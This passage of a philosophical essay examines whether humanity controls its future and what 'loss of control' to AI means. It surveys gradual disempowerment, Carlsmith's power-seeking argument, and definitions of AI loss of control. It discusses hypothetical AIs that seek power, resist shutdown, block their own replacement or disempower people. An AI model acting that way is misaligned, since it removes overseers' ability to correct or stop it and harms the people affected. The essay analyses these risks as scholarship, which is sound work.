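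The weakest assumption is probably that people will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. The paper concedes that nobody knows how to do this reliably yet. It adds that if people keep building more capable AIs without learning how, humans could be permanently disempowered. In that case the future might still be locked in, though not by people.

Values might settle without any deliberate effort if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age, and anyone could cheaply build AIs that were equally good at pursuing any goal. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* also treats immortality as a separate route to lock-in, because death has so far prevented any generation from holding power forever.

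Even without AI, some events could make a feature of the future permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* counts human extinction as a lock-in event, and a large enough asteroid could have caused that at any time. AI would make it possible for the first time to make a detailed set of values permanent. Some of these values could protect people's ability to steer. One of the paper's examples is an institution that ensures future decisions about civilization are made democratically, which could leave each generation free to change almost everything else.

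### The first and last opportunity

Lock-in is some reason to think that humanity's first opportunity to take control might also be its last. People might get another opportunity if a government or an AI ruled the world for two centuries and then fell, but probably not if it could keep its position for millions of years. People living at the start of its rule would have trouble telling which case they were in. Greaves makes this point about a totalitarian takeover, which might seem permanent but turn out not to be.

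It is less clear that AI will take control either way. Many AI systems might compete without any of them choosing the overall result, much as firms and states do now. Governments might also agree to keep AI too weak to take over. The participant who proposed the stronger reply gave no argument against either possibility. If nobody takes control, the opportunity to steer might stay open for a long time, though people might find it harder to use as their competitors become more capable.

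Losing the opportunity also looks easier than using it. People would have to agree on some aims and prevent anyone from building AI that overrode those aims. But one developer might be enough to lose the opportunity, if its misaligned system became dominant, and so might one government that used an obedient system to rule everyone else. Similarly, it takes all ten fleets to force a result of 0, but any one of them can prevent it. Garfinkel adds that humanity could miss its opportunity even if every AI did roughly what its users intended. He compares this to the failure of the Baruch Plan, which had much more to do with politics than with the design of atomic bombs.

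The participant accepts that the stronger reply is less likely to be true than the weaker one, because AI can't be the only opportunity without also being an opportunity. But they think the stronger reply, if true, matters so much more that it might make sense to base most work on AI risk on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the only opportunity, and that a project would do 1,000 units of good if it is and 20 units if it isn't. The first case contributes 100 units to the project's expected value and the second contributes 18, so it makes sense to plan for the unlikely case. If the project would do only 100 units of good in the first case, that case contributes 10, and the second matters more. Nobody has good evidence about which numbers are closer to the truth.

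### Whether an unused ability is worth anything

A critic could grant that humanity has the ability to steer but ask why that matters if people will never use it. Philosophers have discussed similar questions about individuals and groups.

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagines strangers in an underground train who watch one passenger attack another. They aren't an organised group, but together they could easily stop the attacker. Held thinks they can be responsible for failing to act if it is obvious what they should do, and for failing to form a group that could decide if it isn't. Humanity is usually in the second situation. It may not be able to choose a policy on AI now, but its members could build an institution that can.

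People's unwillingness to do something also doesn't prove that they can't do it. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), David Estlund discusses a man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to stop. His selfishness explains why he does it but doesn't make him unable to do otherwise. This partly supports Pablo's reply. But the man could keep the roadside clean simply by deciding to, whereas a fishing owner who decides to hold back doesn't get a result of 0. The owners need assurance about one another as well as better motives.

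Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood propose in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007) that something is feasible for people if they would have a reasonable chance of succeeding were they to try. Whether it is feasible for humanity to limit AI therefore depends on who tries. Governments would probably succeed if they all tried, but a single government would probably fail if the others carried on as before. The claim that humanity "could" control its future may be true of all governments acting together and still give very little guidance to anyone who can only decide for one.

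An ability can be real and still be worthless to people who know nobody will use it. *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, 1986) describes Professor Procrastinate, who is asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could finish the review on time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline, because what he would actually do matters. Others reply that he ought to accept and write the review, since he is able to do both. Either way, an editor who knows he won't write it should ask somebody else.

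People who want to preserve humanity's potential are in a similar position to the editor. If they delay AI by ten years so that states have time to reach an agreement, the delay works only if the states use the time. But the editor needs one review by a certain date, while humanity may have a very long time to get organised. If there is a 1% chance in any century that people will learn to steer and then keep doing so, the chance that they manage it within 10,000 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So an ability can still be worth a great deal even if there is no realistic path to it within anyone's lifetime.

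This depends on the ability lasting. If there is also a 9% chance in each century of losing it permanently, the chance that people ever use it is only 1 in 10. If they could reduce that danger to 1% a century, the chance would rise to 1 in 2. This seems to be the strongest argument for Pablo's reply, because a permanent loss removes every later chance. The critic's best answer is that the centuries may not be independent. If competition makes steering impossible in one century for reasons that will also hold in the next hundred centuries, waiting adds very little to the chance that people ever steer.

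### Whether people would have chosen better

Garfinkel's condition, that the people in control must choose something better than the default, also applies to a missed opportunity. A generation that took control and locked in a terrible idea would have done better to leave things to chance.

Suppose again that the default future is worth 10. If people take control, they may choose well and get a future worth 50, or choose badly and get one worth minus 20. With a 40% chance of choosing well, the expected value of taking control is 8, which is less than the default, so missing the opportunity is no loss. Taking control has a higher expected value than the default only if the chance of choosing well is above about 43%.

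That calculation assumes that people who miss the opportunity get the default future, but misaligned AI might leave them with something worse. If the alternative is an empty world worth 0, people need only a 29% chance of choosing well. So Garfinkel's condition is easier to meet when the only alternative to shaping AI is being replaced by it than when people could also let history continue much as before.

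The condition also depends on who chooses. A few governments or companies would probably have to act for everybody else, and they might choose a future that was very good for them but worse than the default for most people. They could also choose what they thought best and be wrong. Leaving later generations able to reverse the choice would help, because a mistake would then harm only the people who lived before someone corrected it.

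## Humans as the only agents inside uncontrolled systems

Another reply to the no-control objection is that markets and the rivalry between states consist of people, even though nobody directs them. A bakery opens at six because its customers want bread and the baker wants an income. Nobody plans a city's bread supply, and the bread may be expensive or stale, but human wants are the only ones that shape it.

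Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, make the same claim about the whole world, writing that humans' attempts to shape it are currently "the only goal-directed process influencing the future". They think this could change if people automated most of the economy with systems they didn't understand well enough to be sure of the systems' goals. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since beavers also have goals and can flood a valley in pursuing them, but no other animal tries to run systems such as grain markets.

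Outcomes can be bad even if the reply is right. All ten fishing fleets have human owners, and they still end at minus 7. But human owners would have to stop once they could no longer live on their catch, whereas machines fishing for their own purposes might continue even after all the owners had starved.

### What the economy, the state and culture need from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how this restraint works and how AI could remove it. They call a social system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep social systems aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting. But the systems also need human labour and thought to run, so they have to keep most people alive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people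 overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI did her job for less, she would lose her income and the coffee sellers would lose their reason to serve her. A firm that kept her on out of kindness would have higher costs than its rivals. Eventually she might have to compete with machines for basic resources such as land, because a landowner who can rent a field to a wheat farmer for $500 a year or to a data centre for $50,000 needs a strong reason to choose the farmer.

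Early signs could be misleading. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything, so several years of rising pay would be weak evidence that workers were safe. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably lose out first to other people who work with AI. If these people let the AI make the value judgments and win work because they are faster, the work could drift away from human values while people still had the jobs.

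Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers who relied on their subjects for money and armies had to bargain with them, and Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider voting rights partly to this. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. In the spring of 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. So refusal protects people only if enough of the security forces refuse. Replacing those forces with machines that obeyed every order would remove this protection. The state could also fund itself by taxing AI profits and use AI to detect a protest before it grew.

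*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because foreign AI agents could attack them, machines lack the loyalty that strong states rely on, and automation would leave many citizens idle and resentful. That may be right while most soldiers are still human, but resentful citizens threaten a government only if they are able to act against it.

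Beliefs and customs need people to hold them and pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in America in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence limits how harmful a culture can become, because a belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, selected and spread ideas, a belief could last even if it ruined everyone who held it.

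Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. People could then bring out a similar personality in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. Because people posted the conversations, Sydney is stronger evidence that AI can help a pattern spread than that a pattern can spread without people.

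### A general strike at 90% and at 10%

Suppose a government takes in 100 units of revenue a month. It has to spend 70 on soldiers, police and debt payments, and has 120 in savings. Two-thirds of the country's workers go on strike to demand free elections, and the government loses two-thirds of its revenue from labour.

| Share of revenue from labour | Monthly loss from the strike | Revenue left | How long the government can pay its essential bills |
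|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 40 | 4 months |
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 12 months |
| 45% | 30 | 70 | Indefinitely |
| 10% | 6.7 | 93.3 | Indefinitely |

When labour yields 90% of the revenue, the government is short by 30 a month, so its savings run out after four months. The strikers also have to eat, but they will probably win if they can hold out for five months. When labour yields 10%, the government loses less than 7 a month and still has 23 more than it needs. Even if every worker joined the strike, the government would still collect 90 a month.

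The strikers have already lost the power to bankrupt the government when labour's share is 45%, long before it falls to 10%. At 45%, workers still provide nearly half the revenue and may think they are indispensable, and they might learn otherwise only by striking.

The example assumes that strikers can't interrupt the rest of the revenue. Iran's government got most of its income from oil in 1978, but needed workers to produce it. When about 37,000 oil workers went on strike that autumn, output fell from about 6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. A few thousand technicians might have the same power over a state that got most of its income from AI, until machines could also do their work.

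Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects people without jobs to have much more time to protest, and thinks this would give governments a reason to restrict protest. At present, a government that restricts people's movement also stops them from getting to work. Once it no longer needed their work, it would lose very little by imposing a curfew.

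### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison in "The Intelligence Curse", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises. Political scientists and economists have tested the idea for decades, though neither comparison is itself a test.

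In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for income and other differences, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later. Oil dependence as heavy as Nigeria's or Kuwait's went with a loss of about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. Ross found some support for the idea that low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for democracy, and for the idea that oil pays for more police and soldiers.

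But bad government could cause dependence on oil. A country whose rulers scare off other industries will depend heavily on oil, even if oil has no effect on its politics. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data on up to 168 countries from 1800 to 2006. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some results suggested that they became less so.

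Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies kept most of the oil money until governments in developing countries took over the industry in the 1970s. They found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely from about 1980. If they are right, the pattern fits the mechanism rather well, since a government can ignore taxpayers only when it receives the oil money. Kevin Tsui (2011) looked at oil discoveries, which depend more on luck than exports do. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years.

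Countries differ in so many ways that comparisons within one country are probably better evidence. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian towns that receive royalties for oil off their coast. The drilling barely affects the local economy, so the towns differ mainly in how much money their governments get. Those with more royalties reported spending much more on public services, but services and household incomes improved by less than the spending implied, if at all. Luis Martínez (2023) found that in Colombia, extra revenue from local property taxes did more for schools, health and water supply than extra revenue from oil. His finding is fairly direct evidence that where a government's money comes from affects how well it serves people.

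Oil money doesn't always end democracy. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and still is one, so oil may do more to keep autocrats in power than to create them. That is somewhat reassuring for countries that are democracies when AI arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, so no study of oil can show how a government would behave if it needed no people to do its work.

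Foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, but citizens get the free health care and secure government jobs. The state treats foreign workers worse than citizens, even though its economy depends on the workers and could do without the citizens. Employers can easily replace a foreign labourer, and the government can deport one who complains, so the economy's need for labourers gives each of them very little power.

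### Slavery, serfdom and famine

Slaveholders in the United States held nearly 4 million people in slavery in 1860. Cotton planters could not have run their plantations without enslaved workers, and they responded to this dependence with whips and armed patrols. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births for much of the eighteenth century, because planters could buy new captives from slave ships. Only human wants drove these systems, but the systems served the wants of the slaveholders.

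Needing workers can even be a reason to enslave them. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners gain most from forced labour when workers are scarce, because free workers can then demand high wages. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, serfdom declined in England, but over the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe tightened it.

A small example can account for both results. Suppose that keeping a serf costs a lord 5, with 2 for food and 3 for guards, while a free worker asks for 4. The lord hires free workers. If a plague raises the wage to 8, a serf is cheaper. But if towns short of workers start taking in runaways, and guarding a serf now costs 7, a serf costs 9 and the lord goes back to hiring. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011) work out a more general version. Scarcity makes it more worthwhile to coerce workers,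 but it can also give them better places to run to, and either effect can be larger.

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 is further evidence that rulers can destroy people they depend on. The government needed its peasants for grain and labour, yet its policies caused a famine that killed perhaps 30 million people. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that in 1959 death rates were higher in rural areas that had produced more food per person. Officials had decided in advance how much grain to take from each area, and they reduced those amounts too little when the harvest fell short. The government eventually took less grain, imported some and gave peasants back small private plots, but only after millions had died.

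Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and accept that systems made of people have produced murder and genocide. They claim only that people kept some influence over these systems, and that systems which fail to meet basic needs eventually collapse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the paper, also notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that dictatorships go badly wrong even though they rely on people. He doubts that taxes matter much and thinks people's ability to rebel or stop working matters more.

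So being needed guarantees people very little, but it can still be much better than not being needed. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands found that sheep paid better than tenants. A sheep farm needed only a few shepherds, so the landlords evicted thousands of families, many of whom emigrated. Earlier landlords, who wanted tenants to farm the land or serve as soldiers, had been harsh in other ways, but they had a reason to keep them.

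### Firms and states as agents of their own

If List is right that firms and states can be agents, humans are not the only agents with goals even now. A tobacco company can keep trying to sell cigarettes after all its managers have privately decided that people should stop smoking. But the company can act only through people, any of whom can leak a document or resign. Whittlestone and Clarke's claim is therefore probably defensible only if it means that every goal now shaping the future depends on human beings to carry it out.

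AI would matter here even if it had no aims of its own, because institutions could use it to pursue their aims without needing people to carry them out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed published criticism of the paper, Tom Davidson finds it hard to see how the people who run leading states and AI companies could lose power unless their AIs were misaligned. He argues that their AIs could warn them what was coming, and that there are few enough of these leaders to make a deal with each other. Kulveit replies that an institution's AIs would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who often serves it more than they control it. Davidson asks why that person wouldn't notice and change the AIs' goals.

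The answer may depend on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 30% a year. The other has people approve the important ones and grows by 20%. After thirty years, the second has about 8% of their combined business. If human approval lowers growth by only one percentage point, its share is 44%. Its owners would still be a major force at 44% but would barely matter at 8%. Kulveit and colleagues expect a large slowdown, because people are slow and the systems will be complex. Davidson expects a small one, since an owner can delegate all the work and still decide who gets the profits, but neither provides an estimate.

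### Owners and voters without wages

Davidson's main objection is that if machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Those owners can have AIs invest on their behalf. If AIs earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than humanity losing it. He guesses that scenarios in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

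That would still be a great loss for most people. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-owned stock. If all income came from assets owned in those proportions, the other 90% of households would receive about a tenth of it. In an economy ten times the size of today's, that tenth would equal today's entire economy, so most people could be richer than they are now and still have very little say in what the economy did. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

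Kulveit replied that property is worth only as much as the state's willingness to protect it. Welfare payments also depend on the state's willingness to keep making them. In the paper's terms, redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which then has economic power over citizens, who have none over the state. Davidson pointed out that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone whose only income is dividends may starve if they stop.

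Duvenaud compares future human owners to monarchs who once owned everything and became figureheads, and to English aristocrats who held the land and the political connections but missed most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, James II fled, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered those events. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" about why people wouldn't keep a small income forever.

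Alaska offers some evidence about claims to income that don't rest on work. Oil paid for most of the state's budget for decades, and since 1982 the state has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor, facing a deficit, cut the dividend by half to $1,022. Voters were angry, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but the legislature has generally paid less than the old formula would give. So voters kept the dividend but couldn't control its size. The evidence is limited because Alaskans also had jobs and their state could not ignore federal courts.

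Davidson suggests giving everyone investments that the law would forbid them to spend, so that their income wouldn't depend on a new decision every year. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The urgency makes sense if Kulveit and colleagues are right. But a government that relied on this tax would resemble an oil state, so how the money reached people would matter at least as much as the tax.

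Others put more trust in politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by saying that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse and for treating people as onlookers. He expects organised resistance, citing the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. He also thinks Europe, China and the United States are likely to diverge, which would make a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

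Jedlička is right that the paper says little about resistance, and an early movement could change the law while workers still had leverage. His examples are less encouraging about what happens later. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and he accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters' strike won limits on the use of AI while studios still needed their scripts, a situation much closer to the 90% case than to the 10% one.

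### Control or influence

The reply doesn't show that humanity controls its future. Only people took part in the spread of farming, yet they had no way to stop it. Where wages, votes and the risk of mutiny force rulers to take account of people, people influence the result but don't choose it. In Ashby's example, these pressures work more like the room's thick walls than like its heater, because they prevent some extreme temperatures without anyone having set the temperature.

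Particular groups can have control, not just influence. A union that can reliably win a pay rise by threatening to strike controls its members' pay, within limits. But its success doesn't give humanity any more control over its long-run future than the farmers' good harvests did.

The reply does weaken the last step of the no-control objection, because people who have never controlled the future can still lose their influence over it. They may not notice at first, since officials could keep holding elections and signing laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how formal authority might outlast any real influence, and adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. People would find out whether they still had that power when they tried to change a rule that the machines' owners, or the machines, wanted to keep.

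Influence also affects whether people can get control later. Governments signed a treaty to phase out CFCs partly because they needed the votes of people who feared skin cancer. A government that did not need its people could still sign such a treaty, but only if its rulers happened to want it or the systems advising them happened to recommend it.

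## Which sense of control each argument for AI catastrophe needs

To test whether a dispute is only about a word, philosophers sometimes ban the word, as David Chalmers recommends in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Restating each argument for AI catastrophe without the word "control" makes it easier to see what people must have now to be able to lose it. The no-control objection defeats an argument only if it denies that people have that thing.

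### Extinction and second place

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds AI far more intelligent than people, everyone will die. People could die this way even if they had never had any say in where civilization goes.

Grace's outline of the usual case, written for AI Impacts, does end with AIs taking "control" of the future from humans, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources. In the quick version, saying that AIs take control adds nothing to saying that they destroy humanity. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, counts extinction as one form of the permanent disempowerment that he expects AI to cause by 2100. Extinction would leave humans with no power, but most people would object more to the deaths than to the loss of power.

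The extinction argument assumes little about control but a great deal about what AI could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a disaster that killed billions would still not be extinction, because people are spread over the whole planet and some might adapt. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that AI might be more thorough than other disasters because a capable AI could work against every attempt to stop it. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

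Ngo's second species argument can be stated without the word "control". Humans shape what happens on Earth more than any other species does, and AIs might come to shape it more than humans do. Humans have this influence though they didn't choose most of its effects. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that people and their livestock make up about 96% of the weight of all mammals. Nobody set that as a goal, but the prospects of wild mammals still depend on what people do. The no-control objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, because a species can stop being the most influential one without ever having steered anything.

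Ngo's argument has other weak points. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. People will also decide much about how they build AIs, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans. This gives firms and governments some institutional control over humanity's possible successors, which no other species has had. Coming second to AIs also need not be a disaster for humans, unless the AIs want something that conflicts with human needs.

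### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. In 2021, he gave each a rough probability, assuming the ones before it were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AIs that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
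| Building such AIs so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

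"Power" here means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money, computers or weapons. On this argument, then, nearly everyone would permanently lose most of their means of getting what they want. People plainly have such means now. Carlsmith's examples of humans deliberately controlling their surroundings are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon copper mine. A group of states built the collider and a company digs the mine, so these are cases of institutional control, and neither required anyone to direct civilization as a whole.

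The no-control objection is a poor reason to worry less about AI, because accepting it may even strengthen this argument. Carlsmith thinks people might stop AIs from gaining power by responding to early failures with product recalls, laws or agreed bans, and he points out that people have so far refrained from cloning humans. Someone who believes that competition leaves nobody able to choose should think such responses less likely. If that belief raised the probability of full disempowerment from 40% to 80%, the total would double to about 10%.

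Carlsmith mentions a collective choice only when he discusses the last premise. He accepts that sharing power with AIs may turn out to be right for humanity, but he wants people to choose this deliberately rather than have AIs force it on them. That hope looks weak if nobody chooses humanity's path. This doesn't affect the premise, which depends on how much worse the future would be. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats the claim that humans will lose power permanently and the claim that this would be a catastrophe as separate steps.

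A reader can doubt the last premise without mentioning control. Grace argues that people's values differ even after careful thought, so an AI whose values fell within the human range might not make the future worse than other people would. Someone who gave the last premise a 50% probability for this reason would get a total probability of about 2.7%.

### Bales's three kinds of disempowerment

"Disempowerment" can be as unclear as "control". Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that people might mean by it.

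He uses "domination" to mean that AIs have illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilization.

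Domination and incapacitation happen to individuals. Someone who lives under a dictator is already dominated, so AI might only change who dominates them, but they could still be incapacitated by losing their food supply. The no-control objection is about the course of civilization, so it doesn't apply to either harm.

Disenfranchisement concerns the course of civilization, but it requires only influence over that course, and it doesn't matter which humans have it. On Bales's definition, humanity would not be fully disenfranchised even if a single dictator shaped civilization on a whim. The definition also compares people's influence with what they "would otherwise have". If they would have had little anyway, they have little to lose, so the objection can make this loss smaller. To reduce the loss to nothing, it would have to show that people make no difference at all, which Garfinkel doesn't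 claim.

Bales also argues that AIs could gain power without people losing any. When one person gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses something, but a gain in the power to do things need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients can do more as well. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about the power to do things. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about a leading mathematical theorem on power-seeking, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An AI could want that ability purely to help people.

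Whether people lose out depends largely on how much the AIs want. A trading program that only has to advise on one share within the next minute has little use for anyone's land, but one that wants as much money as possible, forever, might use all of it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI need not hate people to harm them, since it could use their atoms for something else. Grace doubts that most goals would lead an AI to take so much. She gives the example of her own wish for some good romance, which taking over the universe might help a little, but which doesn't justify attempting something so difficult. Taking over might be easier for AIs, but she says nobody has shown how much easier.

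Domination also requires the AI to be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to coerce people but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. An AI stronger than that would have little reason to give people orders, though it could still incapacitate them, for instance by covering the world's farmland with solar panels. Even inside the zone, an AI might do better to trade with people, since using force risks retaliation.

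He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are vastly more capable than people and have unbounded goals, but that the evidence for those assumptions is speculative. This challenges the arguments more seriously than the no-control objection does, because it gives a reason to doubt that the loss would happen.

### Losing control of an AI system

Official definitions of "loss of control" are mostly about the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition doesn't explain what "control" means. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is more concrete. It refers to people losing the ability to "reliably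 direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

| Source | When people have lost control of an AI | Does it have to be hard to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | They can't reliably direct, modify or shut it down | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | It operates outside anyone's control | Yes, with no clear way to regain it |
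| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | It operates outside anyone's control | Yes, at extreme cost if at all |
| US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, 2025 | It disobeys instructions, breaks rules, pursues unintended goals or resists shutdown, among other things | No |

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared many such definitions and found no consensus. For example, a translation program that ignored an instruction to leave names unchanged would seem to count as loss of control under the Senate bill's wording, but it would fall far short of the International AI Safety Report's definition.

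Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible. They leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. A government that planned only for these cases could therefore miss the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

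The no-control objection doesn't apply to any of these definitions, since developers can still control most of their systems. In American car safety, "loss of control" can mean that a car turns away from the path its driver intended. A driver can lose control in this sense without ever having controlled the traffic.

Losing control of an AI isn't a catastrophe in itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that even when nobody can regain control, the result won't always be extinction or catastrophe.

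The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers something close to individual control in a different chapter, under the name "autonomy". It describes autonomy as the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them, which resembles Chin and colleagues' definition of control. AI can weaken a person's skills while doing what its operator wants. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after three months of working with it. Many such losses might eventually leave people unable to oversee AI in critical industries, but the report calls such effects highly speculative.

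### Influence that people can't get back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines humanity as permanently disempowered if it has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and has no realistic way of restoring that influence. People could be alive and prosperous and still meet both conditions.

Suppose a country lets an AI set its interest rates. In the first year, parliament could take the job back within a month. Thirty years later, the law is the same, but nobody alive has ever set a rate, and the AI also runs every bank. If the country could still train economists and replace the AI over ten years, it would be badly dependent but would not meet the second condition. If the AI could block every attempt to replace it, the loss would be permanent. The paper warns that neither the severity of a loss nor a failure to recover by a certain date proves that it is permanent.

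The no-control objection has some force here. The paper's sense of "influence" requires that people be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, not just make a difference. Critics can reply that humanity has little power of this kind over its long-term course, so it has little to lose, and that nobody can "restore" what never existed. The test still works if the second condition is about whether people could acquire such influence, though it then tests whether they have lost the potential to gain influence.

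### Garfinkel's three restatements

If AI goes badly, Garfinkel suggests, one of these things may happen:

1. Even the most powerful individuals have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them.
2. Future people are unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
3. Humanity misses a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control of its future.

He claims that none of these requires misalignment, because each is conceivable even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend.

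His claim is easiest to defend for the missed opportunity, since politics alone could cause one, as it did with the Baruch Plan. It also holds for dissatisfaction, since a dictator could use perfectly obedient AIs to run a secret police force that made millions miserable.

But dissatisfaction doesn't cover all of the original worry. If AI killed everyone, no future people would be dissatisfied. An AI could also leave people satisfied by teaching them to want less, as with the prisoner who has learned to want only a tidy cell.

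The claim is least convincing for the most powerful individuals. If AIs do what their users intend, somebody's intentions affect what happens, and the person with the best AIs should have a good deal of influence. Suppose a president has an obedient AI, but a hostile neighbouring country has one just as good. If she moves money from weapons to parks, the neighbour may invade, so she has little influence over her country's budget. She can still decide where to live and whom to marry. Bales also mentions that AI could make the world so complicated that people struggle to understand or shape it. That too would limit her influence over the world more than over her own life. It is much easier to see how she could lose both kinds of influence if AIs with their own goals took power from everyone.

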